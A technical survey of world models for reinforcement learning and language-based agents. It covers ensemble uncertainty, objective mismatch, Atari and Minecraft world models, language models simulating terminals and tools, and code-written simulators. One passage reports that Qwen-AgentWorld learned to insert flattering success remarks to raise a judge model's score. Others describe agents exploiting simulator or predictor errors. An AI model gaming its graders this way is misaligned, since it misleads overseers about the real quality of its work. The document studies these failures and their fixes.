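Policies usually find exploits in situations where the model had little training data. To help locate these situations, engineers train an ensemble of models on the same data from different random starting weights, then measure how much their predictions differ. The models tend to agree only where data are plentiful. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two levers that pay out at random. The training data covered only one lever, and the ensemble's disagreement was about ten times as large for the other.

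Many methods then subtract a multiple of the disagreement from the predicted reward. Suppose a robot can take a route with a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 4, or one with a reward of 8 and a disagreement of 0.5. With a multiple of 1, the scores are 6 and 7.5, so the robot takes the second, more familiar route. MOReL, a 2020 method by Kidambi and colleagues, is stricter. When a rollout reaches a transition with high uncertainty, MOReL sends it to a state it can't leave.

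Short rollouts limit the number of steps over which errors can grow. Model-based policy optimization, which Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts these rollouts from states in the recorded data, so the policy still trains on situations from late in an episode. Replanning also helps. Spieler and Behnke found only small differences between Dream-MPC's predicted and actual returns on the task of swinging up a two-part arm, which they attribute to the short horizon and to replanning after every action.

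Another remedy is to keep collecting real data as the policy changes. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a robot-training system, World-VLA-Loop, that does this because a fixed model fails most often in states that only the changed policy visits.

Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, use disagreement both to collect better data and to discard bad rollouts. They add five small networks to DreamerV3, each of which predicts the encoding of the next frame. The agent gets a bonus for visiting situations where the five disagree, since real experience there improves the model most. Before each policy update, a filter removes suspicious rollouts in two stages:

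1. It flags a predicted state if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the average for that step of a rollout.
2. It discards the whole rollout if at least a quarter of its states have flags.

The filter compares each state with others at the same step because disagreement normally rises as a rollout gets longer. A single threshold for all steps would penalise later states for this rise, and it did worse in Liu and colleagues' tests.

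On a simulated motorway, the new agent travelled 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. The bonus and the filter for doubtful rollouts each improved the reward on their own, and the combination worked best, but the measure of crash intensity rose from 2,449 with DreamerV3 to 3,064 with the new agent. The new agent also had the best score on four of six simulated control tasks and four of five Atari games, though Liu and colleagues chose control tasks and games on which DreamerV3 was weak.

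An ensemble can also miss an error that all its members share. If no recorded match of Pong shows the ball hitting the corner of a paddle, five networks trained on those matches may all predict an ordinary bounce, and their agreement would make the wrong prediction look reliable.

Caution can also reduce the agent's reward. In Ni and colleagues' example, an agent with a large enough penalty always pulls the familiar lever, even if the other one gives far more reward. They instead train a policy with memory across all the models in the ensemble. Some of these models predict that the unknown lever is better and some that it is worse, so the policy learns to try it briefly and then stay with whichever lever gives more reward. This trial loses a little reward when the familiar lever is better.

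The results of Ni and colleagues' method, NEUBAY, are also evidence against preferring short rollouts. An agent that doesn't penalise uncertainty tends to overestimate the value at the end of a rollout. With γ = 0.99, that value has a weight of 95% after 5 steps, but 13% after 200. A long rollout therefore relies less on the doubtful value estimate and more on predicted rewards, which is an improvement if the model is accurate enough. NEUBAY stops a rollout when the disagreement passes a threshold instead of after a fixed number of steps, and its rollouts often last for 64 to 512 steps. Across 33 sets of recorded data, it did about as well as the leading cautious methods, with new best results on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values.

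### Good predictions and poor control

All these remedies leave the model's training objective unchanged, but a model trained to predict well isn't necessarily good for planning. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named this problem. Training maximises the likelihood of the recorded next states, whereas the planner chooses actions to maximise reward.

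Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a running robot, then compared each model's likelihood score with the reward its planner earned. Better predictions tended to go with higher rewards on data from expert runs, but there was no clear relationship on data that covered the whole range of states. In the pole task, the reward peaked at a very different point in training from the lowest prediction error, so stopping at the lowest error would have produced a model that earned less reward.

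The researchers also sabotaged a model. Planning with the original model earned a reward of 176 in the pole task. They then used a search algorithm to adjust only the last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. In the example they plotted, the two models led to similar plans except at a single moment, when the altered model produced a different push. A high likelihood therefore doesn't guarantee a high reward, but the experiment can't show how often this problem arises by accident.

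One remedy is to give more weight to errors that affect decisions. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples close to an expert's path. The planner then needed less data to balance the pole, but this method requires a good path to start with. A model trained only on points very near that path also did worse, because the controller sometimes strayed from it. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes later methods that derive the weights from the agent itself. One of them, VaGraM, scales each prediction error using the gradient of the value estimate. In Pong, an error in the ball's height just before it reaches the agent's paddle would then count for more than an error in the background colour. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) surveys these methods. MuZero goes furthest in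 this direction, since its model isn't trained to reproduce observations.

### Strong agents with weak world models

An agent may also play well even if its world model predicts poorly. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* with five agents: DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, which earlier sections discussed; TWISTER and STORM, which predict latent states with transformers; and Simulus, which predicts tokens. They trained each agent on 100,000 steps of Pong, about two hours of play, and then froze its world model.

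Lu and colleagues first had a model-free policy, trained in real Pong, play inside each world model for up to 512 steps, choosing its moves from the generated frames. Every model made obvious mistakes. In the examples they show, the ball disappears in DreamerV3's model and the player's paddle disappears in DIAMOND's. TWISTER's model gets a contact between ball and paddle wrong, the ball reverses in mid-air in Simulus's, and the paddle in STORM's doesn't respond properly to the controls. These errors had been easy to miss because rollouts with each agent's own policy looked consistent.

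The main test was to train a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's own learning method, and then let it play the real game. The table gives average scores over 20 matches:

| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

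Random play scores −20.7, so the new policies from DreamerV3's and STORM's models had learned nothing useful. DreamerV3's original score of −5.5 is low because it had so little training. That score is close to the published −4.0 that Lu and colleagues cite for the same amount of training, though Alonso and colleagues had listed 18.0 in their comparison.

The pattern extends beyond Pong. Lu and colleagues repeated the test on 26 Atari games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed more than two weeks of computing per game. The new policies scored lower than the originals in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 for TWISTER, 22 for Simulus and all 26 for STORM. The size of the drop varied widely. In Boxing, DreamerV3's score fell from 83 to −1 and Simulus's from 97 to 67. In Freeway, Simulus's score fell by less than a point.

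Lu and colleagues suggest that these agents never needed a reliable simulator. During normal training, the world model only has to be accurate for behaviour close to the current policy's, and new real data keep correcting it as the policy changes. A new policy trained in the world model without these corrections starts with different behaviour and can learn to win points in ways that don't exist in Pong.

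To check this, they froze the world models partway through training while the policies continued to learn and to play the real game. All runs lasted one and a half times as long as normal training:

| When the model was frozen | DreamerV3 | DIAMOND | TWISTER | Simulus | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 20.8 | 21.0 | 14.8 | 20.4 |
| At 50% of normal training | −19.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | 20.5 | −7.2 |
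| At 75% | −21.0 | 14.5 | 7.4 | 18.2 | 11.6 |
| At 100% | −21.0 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 18.9 | 20.0 |

Continual correction is at most part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, freezing the world model would hurt the agent, and freezing it earlier would hurt more. Freezing ruined DreamerV3 and hurt DIAMOND and TWISTER, but only STORM scored lower the earlier its model was frozen, and Simulus did better with a frozen model than with one that kept training.

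Many of the visible failures involved the ball, so Lu and colleagues added a loss that penalised errors in the ball's pixels, which a segmentation program had marked in each recorded frame. They averaged this loss over the ball's area so that its small size no longer mattered. They trained all five models on the same recording, with and without the added loss, and then trained policies on the images the models generated. The loss raised the average score by 5.8 points for DreamerV3, 8.6 for DIAMOND, 12.0 for TWISTER and 11.7 for Simulus. STORM stayed at −21, probably because its main fault was how it responded to the controls. The best policy, trained on DIAMOND's images, averaged −1.0, so it still lost slightly more points than it won.

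The repair also needs careful tuning. Lu and colleagues chose the strength of the new loss by comparing the policies' scores in real Pong, and the wrong strength could make the policies worse. DreamerV3's model led to a score of −13.4 at the best setting and −21.0 at settings ten times weaker or stronger. The choice of recordings could matter even more. Without the new loss, Simulus's score was −16.8 with recordings of DIAMOND's play and 1.0 with recordings of STORM's. The repair also requires someone to know in advance which objects matter, which is easy in Pong, where it is the ball, but much harder on a busy street.

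The comparison between original and new policies used one training run per agent, so any single score in it could be partly luck. But chance is a poor explanation for the overall result, since the new policy did worse in 93 of the 104 pairings of agent and game. The experiments on the repair used three runs per agent.

### A person playing inside Dreamer 4

Two hours of Pong is very little data, and a larger model trained on more data can do much better. Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft, which had learned from 2,541 hours of recordings. The player received a starting image and one of 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall, riding a boat or looking away from an object and back. The player used a mouse and keyboard, and the model generated each frame in response.

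A player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4's model of Minecraft, five in Oasis, and none in Lucid, the latter two being earlier models. Oasis handled simple actions such as opening a door, but after the player placed a few blocks, it tended to fill in large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model put the blocks where the player placed them.

The model is still "far from a full clone of the game", according to Hafner and colleagues. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, although the earlier models covered at most 1.6. Items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time.

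This test resembles Lu and colleagues' use of an outside player, because the person's behaviour did not come from training inside the model. It is an easier test than training an agent in the model, since a person who wants to build a wall plays sensibly and can adjust to small glitches, whereas training searches through millions of steps for anything that raises the predicted reward. The player also never had to repeat the tasks in the real game, so the result measures how well the model responds, not whether skills learned in it carry over.

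Better evidence on that point comes from Dreamer 4's policy, which practised entirely in a frozen model and then made iron pickaxes more often in the real game. Unlike Lu and colleagues' new policies, it started as an imitation of human play and had to stay close to it. Half of the policy's training data came from stretches in which a player completed a task. Hafner and colleagues excluded these stretches from the prediction loss, because a model that learned mostly from successes would predict success too often.

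## Can a pretrained language model serve as a world model?

DreamerV3, MuZero and Dreamer 4 each had to learn their environment from recordings of it. A pretrained language model has already learned from a large amount of text that describes actions and their effects, such as software manuals, bug reports, recipes and match commentaries. A language world model uses this training to predict, in words, how an environment will respond to an action.

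### From the next token to the next state

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens before it. If those tokens describe the history, h, and an action, a, then the probability of an observation made up of the tokens w₁ to wₙ is

p(o | h, a) = p(w₁ | h, a) × p(w₂ | h, a, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | h, a, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model works as a world model when it predicts the environment's response from the preceding text. This prediction is the conditional probability that defines any world model, with text in place of an image. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that the same network can also learn a policy this way, by predicting the next item in the text when that item is an action.

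For Pong, the prompt might give the ball's position as column 104, its motion as four columns to the right per step, and the player's action as "up". A good continuation would put the ball at column 108 and the paddle a little higher. Someone would first have to turn Pong's frames into words, but a computer terminal's commands and output are already text.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao et al., 2026) gives an example from a Linux terminal. An agent types `curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`. The first half requests data from a web server on the same machine, and the second half formats the reply. But Node.js, which the server needs, is missing. To predict what the terminal will print, the model has to infer that the server never started and that nothing is listening on port 3000. It also has to account for the `-s` option, which stops `curl` from reporting the failure. The second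 program therefore receives empty input and prints a particular error message. The language model trained in the paper followed these steps correctly.

Evidence that language models can do this comes from three different situations:

- Prompting: someone asks an existing model to predict the next state, perhaps after showing it a few examples.
- Further training: engineers train the model on recorded transitions, each consisting of a history, an action and the real response.
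- Implicit structure: researchers test whether a model keeps track of the state of the world even though nobody asked it to simulate anything.

Trained models have done far better than prompted ones, so a failure in prompting says little about what training can achieve.

### The early tests

In 2023, Hao and colleagues introduced Reasoning via Planning. According to Zidan and colleagues, one language model proposes actions and predicts the state that follows each one, while Monte Carlo tree search, which MuZero also uses, selects which sequences of actions to explore. In a block-stacking puzzle, for example, the model would suggest a move, describe where the blocks are afterwards and continue from there. This made a language model usable as the simulator in a planner, but it did not settle how accurate the model's descriptions were.

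In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) built a set of state transitions from text games and asked GPT-4 to predict the state after each action. According to Zidan and colleagues, GPT-4 predicted 59.9% of the non-trivial transitions correctly. If every step of a rollout were that hard and the errors were independent, the chance of ten correct steps in a row would be 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was an unreliable simulator.

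*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York had learned the street map. The models almost always proposed a legal next turn. A model that had learned the map should also accept the same onward directions after any two routes that end at the same junction, and it should tell apart routes that end at different junctions. The transformers often failed these tests. A map reconstructed from their output contained streets that don't exist, and the models navigated much worse when detours forced them off their usual routes.

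The result shows that a model can predict the next token almost perfectly and still have a map of the city that makes no sense. It doesn't show that a large language model lacks a coherent picture of a city, because the models tested were small and had learned only from directions. The detours exposed the faults much as Lu and colleagues' unfamiliar policies exposed faults in world models of Pong.

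Since then, language models have become much stronger, and engineers have begun to train them on recorded transitions instead of relying on prompts.

### Accuracy in five text environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared prompting with training. They recorded 40,000 sessions of GPT-4o acting in each of three rule-governed environments and 70,000 in a simulated web shop. For a fifth environment, which imitates online tools, they used 160,000 single exchanges from a public dataset. They then trained two small open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, to predict the environment's response to each action, given the history.

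The table gives the percentage of responses that a model predicted word for word, along with whether the task was complete:

| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
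| WebShop (online shopping) | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench (online tools) | 0 | 0 | 48.9 |

Part of the gap between prompting and training comes from wording. A prompted model can describe the right state in words that differ from the expected ones, and this measure counts that as an error. GPT-5 scored 13% in SciWorld without examples and 49% with three, which suggests that the examples mostly taught it the expected format. A large gap remained on StableToolBench even under a more lenient measure based on shared words, with the trained model scoring 79% and Claude 13%.

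The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and SciWorld also depend on a favourable set-up. The simulator received a full description of the starting state, including things the agent couldn't see, such as the contents of a closed drawer. Accuracy in both environments levelled off after about 20,000 training sessions, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was large enough. In StableToolBench, accuracy was still rising at 160,000 examples.

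To test longer rollouts, Li and colleagues let seven agents carry out whole tasks inside the simulator and then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replays show whether a plan that worked in the simulator also works outside it. These are averages over the seven agents, in per cent:

| Environment | Success when acting in the real environment | Success in the simulator | Success of the replayed actions |
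|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5 | 58.2 | 59.2 |
| SciWorld | 45.4 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| TextWorld | 99.5 | 99.9 | 91.6 |
| WebShop | 30.2 | 21.8 | 20.1 |

Language models can sustain long rollouts in small worlds with fixed rules. WebShop is harder because the simulator has to make up search results without access to the shop's inventory. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results, the actions GPT-4o took in simulation succeeded almost as often when replayed in WebShop as the actions it took there directly. Without the real results, the replayed actions succeeded 56% as often.

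The simulators were also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o. With a SciWorld simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o sessions, replays of the weaker GPT-4o-mini's actions succeeded only 0.49 times as often as its real attempts. Training on the same number of sessions from four different agents raised the ratio to 0.81. The average ratio for those four agents hardly changed.

Replaying an agent's actions in the real environment matters most when the simulator is a prompted model. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) compared a prompted model with a system that reconstructs an environment's constraints from recorded sessions. Agents completed more tasks inside the prompted model, but far fewer of their action sequences worked in the real environment. A prompted model may let an agent take something from a locked cupboard and then describe everything that follows consistently,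 so the agent reaches its goal through a step the real environment would have blocked. This is model exploitation in text, and it can happen even when no training rewards it.

### How Qwen-AgentWorld learned seven environments

Zuo and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained a single model to simulate terminals, software projects, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to software. The model represents screens as text describing their layout. It comes in two sizes, with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters, and Qwen has published the weights of the smaller one.

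They started from existing language models and more than ten million recorded sessions, and trained in three stages:

1. Continual pretraining teaches the model how environments respond. It predicts the tokens of real responses and also studies texts on subjects such as law, medicine and industrial control. Many tools merely repeat their input, so the program leaves out most of the loss from such responses but keeps them in the history.
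2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to reason before it predicts. For each example, a general-purpose model writes three attempts with their reasoning, and a judge model picks the best. The final set contained 7,094 examples.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards good predictions. A judge model scores each one for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality, and a checking program marks some of them right or wrong. The judge's scores count for nine tenths of the reward.

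In the reinforcement learning stage, the model also learned to insert remarks such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, which raised its score from the judge without making the predictions any better. The checking programs and stricter instructions for the judge reduced the problem.

Zuo and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, from 2,170 real responses that five leading models received while working on nine existing sets of tasks. GPT-5.2 judges each prediction against the real response on the same five qualities. Anything the session determines, such as the contents of a file the agent has just written, must match exactly, while process numbers and the versions of preinstalled software only need to be plausible. A separate set of tests relies mainly on programs to check whether predictions follow instructions, reproduce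 errors and keep track of earlier changes.

| Model | Judge's score (0–100) | Programmed checks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| The same model before world-model training | 54.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.8 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.0 | 67.6 |

Training on transitions clearly helped. The smaller model improved even more, from 47.7 to 56.4. But the claim in the paper's abstract that Qwen-AgentWorld "significantly outperforms existing frontier models" is too strong. It leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point on the five qualities that its training rewarded, and three models beat it on the programmed checks. All the models scored lowest on web search, where the best score was 37.8, because the results depend on facts about the live web.

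Another experiment gives better evidence that such a model learns something general. Zuo and colleagues took a model with no earlier world-model training and used reinforcement learning to train it to predict terminal sessions alone. Its prediction score rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on terminals, but also from 52.0 to 63.5 on software projects and from 20.2 to 32.0 on web search.

### Can simulated practice beat real practice?

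Zuo and colleagues also used Qwen-AgentWorld to simulate environments for training other agents. They claim that training in simulation led to better results than training in the real environment alone. They tested this on WideSearch, a benchmark in which an agent fills in a table with facts from the web. Two agents started from the same model, which scored 34.0. During the first 60 training steps, the agent trained with a simulated search engine reached 50.3, while the one trained with a live search engine reached 45.6.

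The simulated engine differed from the real one in two ways. It answered questions about invented worlds, such as one with a 2029 ranking of smartphones that don't exist, so the agent couldn't answer from memory. It was also instructed to leave the full answer out of the search summaries, so the agent learned to open the pages, and its page requests rose from 2.5 to 4.0 per task. With the live engine, page requests fell to 1.5 per task because real summaries often contain enough information.

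On Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step work with software tools, ordinary simulated practice lowered an agent's success rate from 32.4% to 31.5%. Practice with planned difficulties, such as tool errors and missing results, raised it to 36.1%. This result, from one benchmark, shows that a designer can build a more useful training exercise than the real environment happens to provide, but it doesn't show that the simulator was accurate.

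The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes another case in which simulated practice beat real practice, on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. It also warns that a simulator diverges from the real environment as an agent explores states the simulator wasn't trained on.

### Learning to predict before learning to act

A language model can also learn to predict an environment and then act in it, without a separate simulator. Zuo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 35-billion-parameter model to predict single responses from an environment, then tested it as an agent with no further training. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also improved on six other benchmarks, including three with kinds of tasks that were not in the prediction training.

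This may be because the model became better at predicting what its commands would do. In its reasoning, it sometimes wrote down what it expected a command to do before running it, and the training raised the share of correct expectations from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one task, both versions had to fix a mail server that kept rejecting messages. The trained version correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient before the delivery route, so it corrected the list of recipients. The untrained version assumed the opposite order and ran out of time.

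*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does this kind of training without expert demonstrations or a record of which attempts succeeded. The agent first records its own sessions. It then reasons about each action and predicts the next state. A separate network converts the predicted and real states into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The reward is 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

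The reward compares meanings because a state can have several correct descriptions, such as "you see a mug and a tomato" and "you see a tomato and a mug." The method raised a small model's success rate in ALFWorld from 13.0% to 32.6%. Training the same model to reproduce the exact words of each state instead lowered its success rate to 2.8%. Exact-word training worked very well for Li and colleagues' simulators, but those simulators never had to choose an action.

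The advantage shrinks once the agent also learns from success and failure. With that training alone, the agent completed 81.0% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 87.9% when it went through world-model learning first. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, the figures were 38.0% and 43.7%. A reward based on meaning can also score wrong descriptions too highly. "The valve is open" and "the valve is closed" share most of their words and their subject, so one might pass a loose threshold as a match for the other.

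### Predicting what a program or an experiment will do

Meta's Code World Model (2025) applies the idea to software. It is a neural network with 32 billion parameters and public weights, not a world model written as a program. According to Zuo and colleagues, its training data included recordings of actions and their results from code interpreters and isolated test computers, so that it could simulate a program step by step. For a program that sets x to 3 and then doubles it, the model would predict that x is 3 after the first line and 6 after the second. The model can get a step wrong because it only imitates the computer, so running the program is more reliable when doing so is safe and takes little compute.

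Language world models are more useful where acting in the real environment takes a lot of time or compute. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, gives the example of machine-learning engineering, where a single action can mean training a model for hours or days. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a language model to predict what such a run will print, including whether it will crash and with what kind of error. The training data include failed runs because a model trained only on clean runs would be least accurate on faulty programs, where an agent most needs the warning.

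*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted results to reward an agent that proposes changes to how a small language model is built or trained. Judging every proposal by a real training run could take 25,600 runs of about 45 GPU-hours each and cost more than $16 million. Instead, a second language model predicts how much each proposal would help, using records of real experiments in its prompt.

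The agent soon learns to make proposals that the predictor overrates, just as Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player learned to exploit its memory model. Lin and colleagues counter this by running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the predictor's prompt. Without these updates, the predictor eventually ranked proposals worse than chance. When the agent was trained with the updates, its proposals for conventional language models improved text prediction by an average of 0.017 bits per byte in real runs, compared with 0.007 for proposals from GPT-6-sol, a much stronger general model. However, 39% of the trained agent's proposals made the model worse.

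### Agents that don't use an accurate prediction

An agent may fail to benefit from a world model even when every prediction is correct. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that handle both images and text. The agents had to cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole, find their way through a building, move objects with a robot arm, and solve a box-pushing puzzle. At each step, they could try an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it.

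Access to this perfect simulator lowered the average success rate of six models by four to eight percentage points. One model's average stayed the same, while GPT-5 gained one point and GPT-5-mini gained two. When Qian and colleagues forced the agents to simulate before every action, performance dropped further.

The agents differed widely in how often they used the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL-7B used it at least once in 7% of tasks and Llama 4 Maverick in more than 99%, but Llama 4 Maverick's performance also fell the most when it had access to the simulator. In a separate test, models answering questions about images could use a video generator as a world model. Five of the nine models used it less than 1% of the time, and GPT-5 never used it.

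Many agents that did simulate misread the result or kept making new plans without acting on any of them. Others tested only the action they already favoured, so they never found a better one. Agents were also more likely to fail on tasks where they called the simulator more often. Qian and colleagues see this as a sign of confusion, although harder tasks could cause both the extra calls and the failures.

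The simulator for the four physical tasks made no mistakes, so the experiment cleanly separates accuracy from usefulness. But it tested no models from Anthropic or Google, and GPT-5 is no longer new. The problem also isn't universal, since GPT-5's success on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89%. Other designs also do better. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes MCP-Cosmos, in which agents simulate and refine their plans before using real tools, which made their tool calls succeed more often.

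A simple check can also help. In WebShop, buying an item ends the task, so a wrong purchase can't be undone. Li and colleagues had agents use the trained simulator to predict whether a purchase would succeed, and buy only if it predicted success. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% and GPT-5's from 51.0% to 53.3%. All seven agents improved, most by only a few points. Allowing up to 50 checks increased the gain for three agents, reduced it for three and made no difference for one. With this check, the agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate or how to interpret a long rollout, decisions that Qian and colleagues' agents got wrong.

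### Where the predictions go wrong

Language models are good at predicting common responses and familiar errors. They can describe roughly what a compiler prints, what a shop's checkout page contains and what happens when a program can't find a file. On the programmed checks, GPT-5.4 reproduced 89% of terminal errors and Qwen-AgentWorld 78%.

Both models did much worse when a response depended on something the agent had changed many steps earlier. On terminal tests of this kind, GPT-5.4 scored 54% and Qwen-AgentWorld 51%. The models failed to apply the record of the change even though it was in the prompt. Fluent writing can hide such errors from a reader. *MemWM* (2026) reports that standard scores hide them too, because a prediction can share most of its words with the real state and still contain an invented object or break a rule. *MemWM* compares individual facts instead.

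Often the prompt doesn't contain the information at all. The output of a command may depend on thousands of files the agent has never opened. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) notes that a realistic environment's state can be too large to fit into one prompt, so whoever prepares the prompt may leave out a file that matters. Zuo and colleagues found that simulated training helped less when the simulator had too little detail about the starting state.

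The details of a particular machine, such as which version of a compiler is on a given server, are the clearest example of what a model can't learn from general knowledge. AgentWorldBench accepts any plausible version, which is reasonable for a training simulator. But an operator who wants to know whether a command will delete the only copy of a file needs a prediction about that specific server, and a high score on the benchmark doesn't guarantee that the model can make one.

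Language models can do arithmetic, but it is laborious. Qwen-AgentWorld once predicted a file's size correctly by counting its 53 characters one at a time, including the invisible line breaks. In another case, it had to predict the output of a random number generator from a known starting value. That value fully determined the answer, but the model identified the calculation as one it couldn't do and gave output in the right format instead. People who checked the predictions in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) also often found numeric fields with the wrong data type, which could break a program that reads them.

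Truly random events raise a different problem. When Pong repeats the previous action with probability one quarter, a good world model must predict each outcome at the right rate. A language model can produce many samples, but AgentWorldBench compares one prediction with one real response, so it can't show whether the rates are right. An overseer who wants to know how likely a rare accident is would need evidence that the benchmark doesn't collect.

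These errors can make planning worse than not planning at all. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) tested several planners in a small simulated environment. One that used a language model to look two steps ahead scored 0.0, while a simple rule with no world model scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. A planner that looked three steps ahead with a world model written as a program scored 7.5, the same as planning with the environment's real rules. Some of the language model's failures were replies that the software couldn't read and treated as "nothing changes", so the zero doesn't reflect false predictions alone.

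### Is text enough?

The case for text is strongest for agents that work on computers. The output of a terminal or an online tool is already text, so a text description can include everything the agent would have received. Language models also start with knowledge that a world model trained from scratch would lack. DreamerV3 would have to crash many programs to learn what happens when a file is missing, whereas a language model has read about it thousands of times. In support, Zuo and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and colleagues (2025) that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. The proof doesn't settle whether text is enough to build such an agent.

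Yann LeCun, who proposed the JEPA designs, has long argued that a pretrained language model can't serve as a world model. LeCun thinks language carries only a small part of what people and animals learn by watching and handling things, and that predicting words doesn't teach a system how objects move. Fei-Fei Li similarly argues in the essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025) that language models are fluent but lack grounding in physical space, and that AI needs models of three-dimensional worlds that it can see and act in.

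*AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) raises a different objection, that training on next-token prediction doesn't require a network to keep a stable record of what is true in the world. The network only has to extract what it needs to produce the next piece of output. This weakness is hard to see in text tasks because the prompt already contains a description of the world that a person or program has kept up to date. In an interactive environment, the model has to update the description itself. The low scores for remembering earlier changes in a terminal support this objection, but the long rollouts in ALFWorld show that training can overcome the weakness in a small world.

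The evidence on images is less clear. In the three domains with screens, Qwen-AgentWorld came fifth with a score of 59.7, compared with 61.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gap to the other models' training on images. The gap is small, but it may be larger for other kinds of images, because screens consist largely of words and boxes, which text describes well.

Text descriptions leave out much more in physical tasks. A few numbers can describe a frame of Pong completely, but when a robot arm picks up a cup, the sentence "the gripper now holds the cup" omits the angle of the grip and the weight of the water inside, which can determine whether the cup slips.

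## Can the world model be a program that people can read and check?

A language model can write a simulator instead of acting as one. In WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes a Python program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state and the reward. The agent then only has to run the program, which, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, requires no further calls to the language model and so takes little computation. A person can also read the program line by line, which nobody can do with the weights of DreamerV3 or of Meta's Code World Model.

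### Repairing a rule of Pong

Suppose a language model receives a description of Pong and recordings of a few games, with the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles as numbers. Row 0 is at the top of the screen, and the agent's paddle is at column 140. The first draft might contain these rules:

```
function next_state(ball, paddle, action):
    if action is "up":    paddle.row = paddle.row - 4
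    if action is "down":  paddle.row = paddle.row + 4
    ball.column = ball.column + ball.speed_right
    ball.row    = ball.row + ball.speed_down
    if ball touches the top or bottom wall:
        ball.speed_down = -ball.speed_down
```

A test program runs the draft on each recorded state and action, then compares the result with the state that really followed. The draft passes while the ball is in flight. It fails on a transition where the ball starts at column 136, moves right by four columns and meets the paddle. The draft puts the ball at column 140 with a speed of 4, but in the recording its speed is now −4. The test program sends this mismatch back along with the code, and the language model adds the missing rule:

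```
    if ball.column >= 140 and ball is level with the paddle:
        ball.speed_right = -ball.speed_right
```

The test program then reruns every test, because a repair can break a rule that used to work. This time they all pass. But suppose the recordings only contain hits near the middle of the paddle, and in the real game the ball bounces off at a steeper angle when it hits near the end. No test covers this, so the world model will keep predicting the wrong angle for those hits. Someone who knows Pong could notice the missing rule by reading the code.

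### Planning descriptions and game engines

The rules can also take the form of a planning description, which lists the conditions and effects of each action. For a delivery robot, "pick up the parcel" might require an empty gripper and a parcel within reach, and would leave the parcel in the gripper. Guan and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write such descriptions, corrected them with feedback from people and a checking program, and gave them to a conventional planner. This format suits tasks made up of distinct steps better than the continuous motion of a ball.

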